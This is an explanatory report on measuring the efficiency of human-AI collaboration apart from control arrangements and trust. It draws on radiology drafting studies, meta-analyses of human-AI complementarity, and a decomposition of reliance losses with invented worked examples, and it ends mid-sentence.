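# Can the efficiency of human-AI collaboration be studied apart from control and trust?

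## What do efficiency, control and trust mean, and what would separating them involve?

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a translation or a piece of software. Researchers in medicine, computer science, economics and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) usually report how fast or how accurate the pair is. Control and trust can both affect those figures. Control is the person's actual power to direct, check, change or stop what the AI does, and to make the final decision. Trust is the person's attitude or expectation that the AI will do the task well. Whether researchers can study the pair's efficiency apart from control and trust depends partly on evidence and partly on what "apart" means.

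### A radiologist and a draft report

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) followed radiologists in a 12-hospital academic health system where a generative model drafted a report within seconds of each X-ray. The radiologists checked and edited the draft in their usual reporting software, then signed it. They took a mean of 159.8 seconds per report over 11,980 X-rays, compared with 189.2 seconds for a matched set they had read before they first used the model. The saving was 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, with a margin of error of 21.5 seconds. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started from a draft, scored 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy.

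Efficiency means the correct or usable results a person and an AI achieve together for the time and money spent. Time savings alone therefore cannot establish efficiency, since using AI drafts could save half a minute per report but introduce a mistake into every tenth one. The time measured also has to include checking, which can cancel the savings. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants and flight decks, cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer added to their workload. Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024), in *Ironies of Generative AI*, extended her argument to systems that write text and code, where the user's job shifts from producing the work to evaluating it.

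To score its results, a study needs ground truth, a known correct answer to compare each decision with. An X-ray often has none when it is read. Huang and colleagues used other radiologists' judgement instead, but those reviewers were unanimous on only 61.4% of the cases, so the study could have missed a small loss of accuracy.

The X-ray result is a case of augmentation, meaning that the person with AI does better than the person alone, whether or not the AI alone would do better still. Complementarity is a stricter standard, under which the pair must do better than either would alone. Testing for it requires a score for the AI working alone, which the X-ray study lacks because its reviewers saw only reports that a radiologist had signed. The distinction matters because, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, many experiments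 in which the AI was the more accurate partner found that the pair did worse than the AI alone.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Huang and colleagues list no measure of trust, but they did log how much the radiologists edited the drafts. The median change, counted in words altered, added or deleted, was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts. Heavy editing is not the same as low trust, because trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour.

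The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, process control and other automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the decision to rely on it.

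An online experiment from October 2026 found a gap between people's trust in an AI and their intention to delegate to it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people at a Milan engineering university seven short videos, each with an AI's answer to a question about it. After each one, participants rated their trust on a five-point scale, then said whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it and verify the output, or delegate fully. When participants' trust rose above their own average, they were much more likely to choose an option that delegated more to the AI. But 37 of the 64 choices made at the highest trust rating were to verify the output, and 26 of the 153 made one step down the scale were to reject the AI's help. These are stated intentions,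 and what people actually do could differ even more from their trust ratings.

Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The managers' presence made the operators rely on the automatic controller, but there is no reason to think they trusted it more as a result.

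Reliance means how often a person follows the AI in cases where the two would have answered differently. Finding those cases requires some record of what the person would have answered alone. An edit log is not enough, because a radiologist who leaves the drafted words "no fracture" untouched may have deferred to the AI or may have looked at the bone and seen no fracture. Over-reliance is following the AI more often than would give the best expected result, and under-reliance is following it less often. If a draft has a 95% chance of being right and the radiologist's own reading has an 80% chance, following the draft is sound even when it turns out to be wrong, because the standard is the expected result.

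Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in each case. It combines two properties that Lee and See describe separately: calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do, and resolution, how finely the person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who places 80% trust in every draft from a system that is right 80% of the time matches its average accuracy but has no resolution. If the heavier editing of non-chest drafts reflects poorer drafts, a radiologist with calibrated trust would check a knee report more carefully than a chest report.

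### Who does what, and who decides

A control arrangement is the rule for who does what and who decides. For X-rays, the main arrangements range from the AI giving occasional advice to the AI working alone.

| Control arrangement | What happens with an X-ray |
|---|---|
| Advice on request | The radiologist reads the image and consults the AI only when she wants to. |
| Own answer first | The radiologist records a finding, then sees the AI's finding, then decides. |
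| AI answer first | The AI marks a suspected finding, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it before writing the report. |
| Shared work | The AI measures and compares with older images while the radiologist interprets. She can take over any part. |
| Approval of each action | The AI moves the case forward step by step and waits for her consent each time. |
| Review of finished work | The AI writes the whole report. The radiologist checks, edits and signs it. |
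| Stepping in when needed | The AI issues reports itself and passes on only the cases that meet a set rule. |
| AI alone | The AI issues every report, and at most someone watches. |

Scales of this kind go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the single scale by giving separate levels to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the X-ray case, the AI does much of the analysis and drafting but cannot issue a report. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe a similar range for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. They name five levels after the user's role: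 operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading a company's own agents by risk, uses the same five levels.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), many respondents wanted an AI that does most of a task but leaves the consequential decisions or the final approval to them. One wanted it to find appointment times on its own but ask before confirming any.

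Anyone studying human-AI work has to decide when the person sees the AI's output, what the person may change and whose answer counts. Huang and colleagues studied a single radiologist reviewing finished work. In the trial reported in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists edited the AI's drafts and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised them. The tasks are nearly the same, but in the trial a second reader could catch errors the first had missed, so time or accuracy figures from one set-up are a poor guide to the other. The order of steps also matters. According to the research summarised in *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people decide faster when they see the AI's recommendation first, but rely less on mistaken recommendations when they commit to a provisional answer beforehand.

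Many authors do not state their choice. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed research on "human-AI teaming". At one stage of screening, they cut 252 papers to 141 by excluding those that used the phrase only for the performance of a system containing people and AI, without describing the set-up further. Among the 54 experiments they finally analysed, they found five main types of team. The most common, with 18 studies, was a single person taking advice from a single AI. They doubt that findings transfer from one type to another.

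A person may also have less control in practice than an arrangement gives them on paper. Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without use, so an operator who is there to take over in an emergency gets steadily worse at doing so. If a computer makes decisions faster and using more factors than a person can follow, the person cannot check in real time that it is working correctly. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and it drifted off course for 24 hours, during which the crew could have intervened at any time but did not.

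### Three things that "apart" can mean

One way to study efficiency separately is to hold control and trust fixed in an experiment and vary something else, such as the quality of the AI. Control arrangements are relatively easy to fix. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. How people behave under those arrangements is harder to fix. In the experiment behind *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), one group was explicitly told to rely on an AI assistant as much as possible. They delegated only modestly more than a group free to choose, and some of them rarely or never used the assistant. Trust is harder still to fix because it is an attitude, which experimenters can't assign. They can give everyone the same practice and the same information about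 the AI's accuracy, or randomly assign people to groups so that trust starts out equal on average. But trust can still change during the session, and people will probably come to trust a better AI more.

Another way is to divide a measured loss into parts by calculation. Guo and colleagues start from the gap between the result people reached and the best result they could have reached by choosing between their own answers and the AI's. They attribute one part of the gap to following the AI too often or too rarely, and the rest to following it in the wrong cases. The method requires ground truth, the AI's answer, the person's final decision and the person's own answer before seeing the AI's. Collecting that earlier answer can change the arrangement being studied. If Huang and colleagues had asked radiologists to write down their own reading first, the arrangement would have been different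 and probably slower.

The remaining meaning of separation is not measuring control or trust. Many studies do this, but both still affect the result. Radiologists counted as users in the X-ray study only if they had worked from the draft on at least ten X-rays, so anyone who distrusted the drafts and avoided them would not be among the users. The 15.5% saving therefore applies to radiologists who were willing to use the drafts, under one control arrangement.

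### Why researchers isolate efficiency

There are still good reasons to separate efficiency from control and trust. An experimenter who changes one thing at a time can tell what caused a difference. If a new tool is introduced together with a new approval rule and a training course, any of the three could explain it. Comparing studies also requires keeping something constant. Chiatti and colleagues generated the AI's answers in advance so that everyone in the same condition judged the same material. In a live conversation, each participant would have received different answers, but the fixed answers also meant that nobody could steer the AI by asking again.

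Studying these factors together also takes many participants. Two levels each of AI quality, control and trust make eight groups, and every group needs enough people. Chiatti and colleagues had four versions of their interface and two waves of recruitment, which left between 3 and 11 participants in each combination, and they treated differences between the conditions as exploratory. In a hospital, measuring trust also takes up working time. Huang and colleagues drew their times from logs that the reporting software already kept, but a trust questionnaire after each X-ray would have taken up much of the half minute they were trying to detect. For a health system short of radiologists, a prompt answer on time and accuracy is useful even without data on control and trust.

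### When the effect of one factor depends on another

How well an isolated result applies elsewhere depends on whether the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital stops asking radiologists to approve each sentence of a draft and asks them to review the finished report instead, and that this saves 40 seconds per X-ray. Among radiologists with calibrated trust, errors stay at 2 per 100 reports. Among radiologists who believe every draft, errors rise from 2 to 8. The interaction is the difference between these two changes, which is six errors per 100 reports. Researchers who studied only the first group would recommend the change to everybody. If the rise had been the same in both groups, they could have studied either group, and they could have examined control and trust separately and added up the effects.

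Researchers can test for interactions only between factors they have recorded. Huang and colleagues tested whether the time saved depended on the type of X-ray, chest or other, and found no evidence that it did, though with 12 radiologists reading the chest images and 15 the others, they could have missed a modest difference. They could not test whether it depended on trust, because they had not recorded it. The radiologist may matter more than the image. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, AI drafts made one radiologist 27% faster, a second 11% faster and a third 9% slower, though neither of the last two changes was statistically significant. The overall saving of about 8%, also not significant, does not reflect how much the three differed. Three radiologists are too few to explain the differences, which could come from trust, habit,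 typing speed or chance.

Older research on automation offers a clearer case. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people ran a simulated control task under different divisions of labour with the machine, and the automation failed several times. Performance improved most when the machine carried out the task, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered worse. If the automation had never failed, the experiment would have shown only the benefit.

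## Do people working with AI outperform the better of the two alone?

On average, people working with AI do not outperform the better of the two alone, although they usually do better than people working without AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment scored the person alone, the AI alone and the pair on the same task. Many had several conditions or measures, so the experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, each comparing a pair with a baseline.

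### The pooled result

The experiments scored different things, such as the share of images people classified correctly or the quality of a text. Vaccaro and colleagues put these scores on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the pair's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores between participants), with a correction for small samples. A negative g means the pair did worse than the baseline. If the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of -0.23 means the pair's accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

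| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | -0.23 | -0.39 to -0.07 |
| The same, in deciding tasks | -0.27 | -0.44 to -0.10 |
| The same, in creating tasks | +0.19 | -0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person is better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI is better alone | -0.54 | -0.71 to -0.37 |

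Combining people with AI therefore usually produced augmentation but not complementarity. The shortfall against the better of the two is small by the usual conventions but fairly stable. It stayed between -0.28 and -0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out one experiment or paper at a time. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish their failures.

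About 85% of the effect sizes came from deciding tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 came from creating tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The average effect for creating tasks was positive but could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need a person's ideas with routine filling-in that AI does well. In most of the deciding tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

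### Who is better alone, and who decides last

The largest difference in the table is between tasks where the AI alone outperforms people alone and tasks where people alone do better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people working with the AI 69%. When it was classifying images of birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people working with the AI 90%.

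A person who sometimes follows the AI and sometimes her own judgement, without being able to tell which is right, will score between what she and the AI would each score alone. The 69% for hotel reviews is in that range, but the 90% for birds is above both separate scores, which requires some ability to tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, though they did not test this.

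The control arrangement could also explain the reversal. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the weaker partner decided whenever the AI was the stronger one. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from -0.42 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence either way.

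### Does the result hold for newer AI?

The 2024 meta-analysis covers experiments only up to mid-2023, and most of them used AI that classified or predicted rather than generated text. The shortfall also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same researchers have since pooled only experiments on generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = -0.35, interval -0.52 to -0.18). Excluding eight experiments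 with outlying results changed the second effect to g = -0.20.

The newer shortfall rests on far less evidence than the newer gain. Only 171 of the effect sizes, about 9%, came from experiments that also scored the AI alone. Researchers may be more likely to include that score when they expect the AI to do well, which would make the shortfall look more typical than it is. Peer review also takes months, so few of these experiments can have used the strongest models of late 2026. If the earlier pattern holds, stronger models will make complementarity harder to reach wherever a less accurate person keeps the final decision. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports an exception to the average shortfall. People in conversation with the language model GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone.

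### Could participants learn when to trust the AI?

Most experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people little chance to find out when the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines all 74 studies. In a typical study, participants did about 30 tasks in a single session, with no practice beforehand. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions with outcome feedback, which told participants whether they had been right.

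Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = -0.31, 95% credible interval -0.48 to -0.11; a credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval, -0.18 to 0.48, included zero. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. Without feedback, a person can't tell whether persuasive explanations tend to come with correct answers.

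This evidence is correlational. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason, such as an easier task or a more suitable AI. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the results held, but unrecorded differences could still explain them. The positive figure also comes from only 24 effect sizes in four studies, so one unusual study could strongly influence it.

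If feedback does cause the improvement, the pooled shortfall partly reflects beginners who had no chance to learn how much to trust the AI. Even then, experienced staff might not do better, because nearly all the experiments with feedback gave it after every case, while a radiologist may never learn whether a particular report was right.

### Do these studies belong in one average?

Berger and colleagues also recorded when participants saw the AI's output, which is one part of the control arrangement.

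| When the person saw the AI's output | Effect sizes |
|---|---|
| While deciding | 236 |
| After giving their own answer | 114 |
| Only on request | 8 |
| After a delay | 8 |
| When the system detected a need for advice | 4 |

Only two of the 370 cases had the AI carry out its solution unless the person vetoed it, and none of the experiments took place in a real workplace. The average therefore mostly describes one person in a laboratory or online study who receives advice and then decides, rather than AI that acts by itself while a person steps in when needed.

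Other parts of the arrangement can be hard to recover from published papers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read in full 86 papers on human-AI teaming and related work. Only 20 specified who could see the AI's output, for instance one participant or the whole group. Most of the others said only that the AI was visible. Of 74 papers that looked like direct evidence at screening, 36 turned out to be something else, such as theory or a study whose arrangement the reviewers could not work out.

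Papers also used the same terms for very different situations. Of 27 papers about one person working with one AI, 14 used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination". Shi and colleagues contrast a study of endoscopists who judged videos with AI support with a study of doctors and nurses who worked with an AI in simulated four-person intensive care teams. Only the intensive care study provides evidence about how clinicians coordinate with one another, so a pooled estimate of AI's effect on "clinical teamwork" should not include both.

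Shi and colleagues chose their papers to expose problems of this kind, so 20 out of 86 is not an estimate for the whole field. Their readers also often disagreed. Two of them agreed on who held authority in only a third of the papers they both coded. The missing detail matters less for the 2024 meta-analysis than for research on groups, because it is usually obvious who sees the output when one person works with one AI.

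Shi and colleagues propose that, before pooling results, reviewers compare studies by who has authority over the AI's output, who has which expertise, how long the working relationship lasts, who sees the output and what is at stake. By that standard, it is reasonable to average experiments in which online workers receive private advice on low-stakes questions. It is harder to justify including studies of doctors, students and programmers in the same average, as Vaccaro and colleagues did, although they acknowledge that this variety limits comparison.

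The audit is also relevant to using AI agents to pool studies. Shi and colleagues asked two language models to classify the 86 papers from titles, abstracts and similar details, in four separate runs. All four runs agreed on 53 papers, but for 17 of those, the researchers had reached a different answer after reading the full text. In *AutoAnalysis*, a second model agreed with 90% of the first one's screening decisions, which is weak evidence of accuracy if different models tend to make the same mistakes. Unlike the models in Shi's test, however, the agents read the full text before including a paper. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves call for larger independent checks.

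### Why a more accurate AI can be a worse partner

The AI was equally accurate on hotel reviews and birds, yet the pairs scored 69% and 90%. An earlier theoretical paper showed that the more accurate of two AIs can even be the worse partner. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts the AI's answer or does the task herself. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs β. Doing the task herself costs λ in time and effort, and she then gets it right with probability a. The AI reports a confidence h, which she takes as the true chance that its answer is right. Her expected payoffs are:

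- accepting: h - β(1 - h)
- doing it herself: a - β(1 - a) - λ

Accepting the AI's recommendation is at least as good as doing the task oneself when h ≥ a - λ/(1 + β), where h is the AI's confidence, a is the person's accuracy, β is the penalty for a wrong answer and λ is the penalty for the effort of doing the task, with a correct answer worth 1. Bansal and colleagues mainly used a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, which puts the threshold at 75% confidence. Below it the person does the task herself, so improving the AI's accuracy there helps only if it lifts the AI's confidence past the threshold.

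Take two invented AIs. The steady one is 85% likely to be right in every case. The uneven one is 99% likely to be right in half the cases and 61% likely in the other half, which makes it 80% accurate overall. Both report their confidence correctly. The average payoff per case depends on what the person does:

| What the person does | Steady AI (85% accurate) | Uneven AI (80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
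| Accepts every answer | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Does every task herself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepts only at 75% confidence or more | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Which of the two AIs is the better partner depends on how the person relies on them. The less accurate AI is better for someone who trusts it more in the cases where it is more confident, but worse for someone who trusts it blindly. The ranking also depends on control, since a rule that the person must do every task alone would make the AIs equally useless.

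Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by training AI models to maximise the pair's expected payoff rather than their own accuracy. With one simple model on artificial data, accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the payoff the pair actually earned rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the expected payoff usually rose but the payoff actually earned fell. The experiments used a simulated user who always made the rational choice, not human participants. The paper therefore shows that a less accurate model can be more useful to a partner, but it doesn't provide a dependable way to train better partners.

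### Members of the public with medical questions

A randomised trial at Oxford found a much wider gap between how well an AI performed alone and how well people performed with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten that doctors had written. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which conditions they thought relevant. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

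Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing care and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only some of the necessary details. Participants then struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which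 is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

Both losses depend on control, because the participant decided what to tell the model and which suggestions to keep. A doctor would have asked for the missing symptoms. Misplaced trust may also have contributed, but it cannot explain cases in which the model never received the important detail.

Tests without real users did not predict these results. In some cases a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions related to a scenario while people using it scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing information.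 Testing this would require trials with people, because the 2024 models already did very well at naming conditions when they had the full description.

### What the average can and cannot tell

The pooled results are a useful default. If a company's AI is more accurate than its staff, and the staff see the AI's advice before deciding, the company should expect them to do better than they did without the AI but worse than the AI alone. It would need its own evidence to expect them to outperform the AI.

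The average is a poor forecast for any particular workplace. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation among the 370 effect sizes, and the rest reflects real differences between experiments, most of which remain unexplained. The average could depend heavily on the mix of control arrangements. As an invented example, say g is +0.1 when people answer first and -0.4 when they see the AI's answer while deciding. With 114 effect sizes for the first arrangement and 236 for the second, as in the 2024 meta-analysis, the simple average is -0.24. If those counts were reversed, it would be -0.06, with no change in the people or the AI.

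Average performance can also obscure why a person is involved. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 meta-analysis, an anonymous reviewer of an early draft objected that people supervise AI in bail decisions and radiology because of rare, serious errors. A pair could score below the AI on average and still be safer. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and suggest measures that give more weight to more serious errors.

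They also ask researchers to report time and money, because accuracy alone is a poor measure of efficiency. There is still little such evidence in medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, could pool only three results on time. The average difference was 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes less to five minutes more.

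The 2024 dataset contains only average scores for each experimental condition and no record of individual decisions, so no one can work out from it how much of the shortfall comes from misplaced trust and how much from the control arrangement.

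## Can the cost of misplaced trust be calculated separately?

If researchers have a record of every decision, rather than only averages, they can calculate how many correct answers people lose by following an AI when it is wrong. Because the record covers behaviour rather than attitudes, this figure measures the loss from misplaced reliance, not misplaced trust. The case for calculating this loss separately is strongest in experiments where a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then chooses between the two.

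### Why counting outcomes is not enough

Experimenters often judge reliance by how each case turned out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the usual categories for cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's:

| | Person keeps her own answer | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

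By this standard, people should accept the AI's answer when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that the standard does not distinguish between two failures. A person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or she may judge the likelihood correctly and still choose badly, for instance because she misunderstands the consequences of a mistake. Telling her how accurate the AI is could correct the misjudgement, but it would not help if she had misunderstood the consequences.

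Counting outcomes also gives the same weight to close calls and obvious mistakes. Someone who rejects a correct answer gets the same mark whether the AI was slightly or far more likely than she was to be right. The diagnosis can also conflict with the pair's overall performance. When a pair does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have followed the AI too rarely. But in several such experiments, researchers who counted outcomes found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong answers, which suggests that people followed the AI too often.

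### Splitting the loss in two

Guo and colleagues instead compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the same information, works out the probabilities correctly and picks whichever of the two answers has the better expected score. This lets them separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses the cases in which to follow it. They use five quantities:

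- Reliance level (γ): the share of disagreements in which the person's final answer is the AI's.
- Rational baseline (R₀): the average score of the AI alone or the person alone, whichever is higher.
- Rational benchmark (R): the rational decision-maker's average score when choosing case by case.
- Mis-reliant benchmark (Rₘ): the rational decision-maker's average score if she has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
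- Actual score (B): the real person's average score with the AI.

The possible gain from choosing well is Δ = R - R₀, and both losses are fractions of it:

- reliance loss = (R - Rₘ) / Δ
- discrimination loss = (Rₘ - B) / Δ

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. To find Rₘ, researchers take the cases where a participant disagrees with the AI and rank them by how much more likely the AI is to be right than she is. They then give the AI's answer to cases from the top of the list down until they reach her reliance level.

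These losses only partly match the two failures that outcome counts don't separate. For example, someone who underestimates the AI's accuracy by 20 percentage points in every case holds a false belief, but she still ranks the cases correctly, so all of her loss is reliance loss.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with these invented results:

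| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 700 | 100 |
| Person wrong | 150 | 50 |

The AI alone scores 850 and the person alone 800, so the baseline is 850. They disagree in 250 cases. Someone who always chose the right answer in those cases would score 950, so the possible gain is 100.

Now suppose the person cannot tell who is right and follows the AI in a random 40% of the disagreements. The AI is right in 60 of those 100 cases, and she is right in 60 of the other 150. With the 700 cases that both got right, her score is 820.

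A rational decision-maker who had to follow the AI in 100 of the disagreements would choose 100 in which it was right. In the remaining 150, the person's own answer would be right 100 times, giving a score of 900. The reliance loss is (950 - 900)/100 = 0.5 and the discrimination loss is (900 - 820)/100 = 0.8. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she scores below the baseline.

| How the person handles disagreements | Score | Best score at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
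|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI in a random 40% | 820 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Follows the AI in a random 60% | 830 | 950 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always follows the AI | 850 | 850 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always picks the right answer | 950 | 950 | 0 | 0 |

The AI is right in 150 of the 250 disagreements, so the ideal reliance level is to follow it in 60% of them. But someone who picks that 60% at random scores only 830. That person followed the AI as often as they should have but in the wrong cases, so an experimenter counting outcomes would record 60 cases of over-reliance and 60 of incorrect self-reliance.

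The two losses add up exactly, but they do not show how much a real person would gain from correcting only one of them. In the example, the reliance loss at 40% is 50 correct answers, but raising her reliance to the ideal 60% gains only 10, because she still cannot tell which answers to follow. The reliance loss measures how much a better reliance level would help someone who already chose perfectly when to follow the AI. She would gain 30 by following the AI every time, which Guo and colleagues' definitions count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues expect that action against one loss will usually affect the other.

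*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the AI's effect on a person more simply, as the value of its information minus a penalty for misusing it. In the 40% example, the AI's answers could have raised the person's score by 150, from 800 to 950. Misuse reduced that gain by 130, to 20. When the penalty is larger than the value, people do worse with the AI than without it.

### What the person could have known

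Setting the benchmark at 950 means assuming that the person always has enough clues to tell who is right. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information people have when they decide.

Suppose the person can only tell whether a case looks familiar or unusual, and that the 250 disagreements divide equally between the two. The AI is right in 110 of the 125 familiar cases and 40 of the 125 unusual ones. Her best policy is to follow the AI in all the familiar cases and none of the unusual ones, which scores 895. The ideal reliance level falls from 60% to 50%. If she follows the AI in a random 40% of disagreements, her reliance loss becomes 0.42 and her discrimination loss 1.24, although her behavior has not changed.

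Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they treat the recorded data as a complete description of the possible cases and their answers. If every case is unique, the rational decision-maker then knows each answer in advance, which is unrealistic. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and let her distinguish only between groups. Their conclusions about three earlier experiments held under both methods.

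A person may also use information that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's long acquaintance with a patient. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) study systems that assign each case to either a person or an AI. Such a system has to identify which of them is better on each case, and they show that it cannot do this when the person relies on information the system cannot observe. Researchers calculating a benchmark from recorded data face much the same difficulty.

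### What the split revealed in earlier experiments

One experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed used questions from the US law school admission test. People working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone, but explanations of the AI's answers brought no further improvement. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. Making participants more sceptical in general would therefore have helped little, whereas explanations that helped them spot the AI's mistakes could have improved their performance much more.

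In another of the experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal choices between the two would barely have improved on the AI alone. The lack of complementarity therefore came mostly from the task and the AI, rather than from how people relied on it. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy did better than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the accuracy were better at choosing when to follow the AI.

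### Counting the same evidence twice

Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between two answers. In practice, people often weigh the AI's evidence against their own, and the two may overlap. A radiologist and an AI may both suspect pneumonia because of the same faint shadow. If she treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she counts the shadow twice.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this problem with four quantities:

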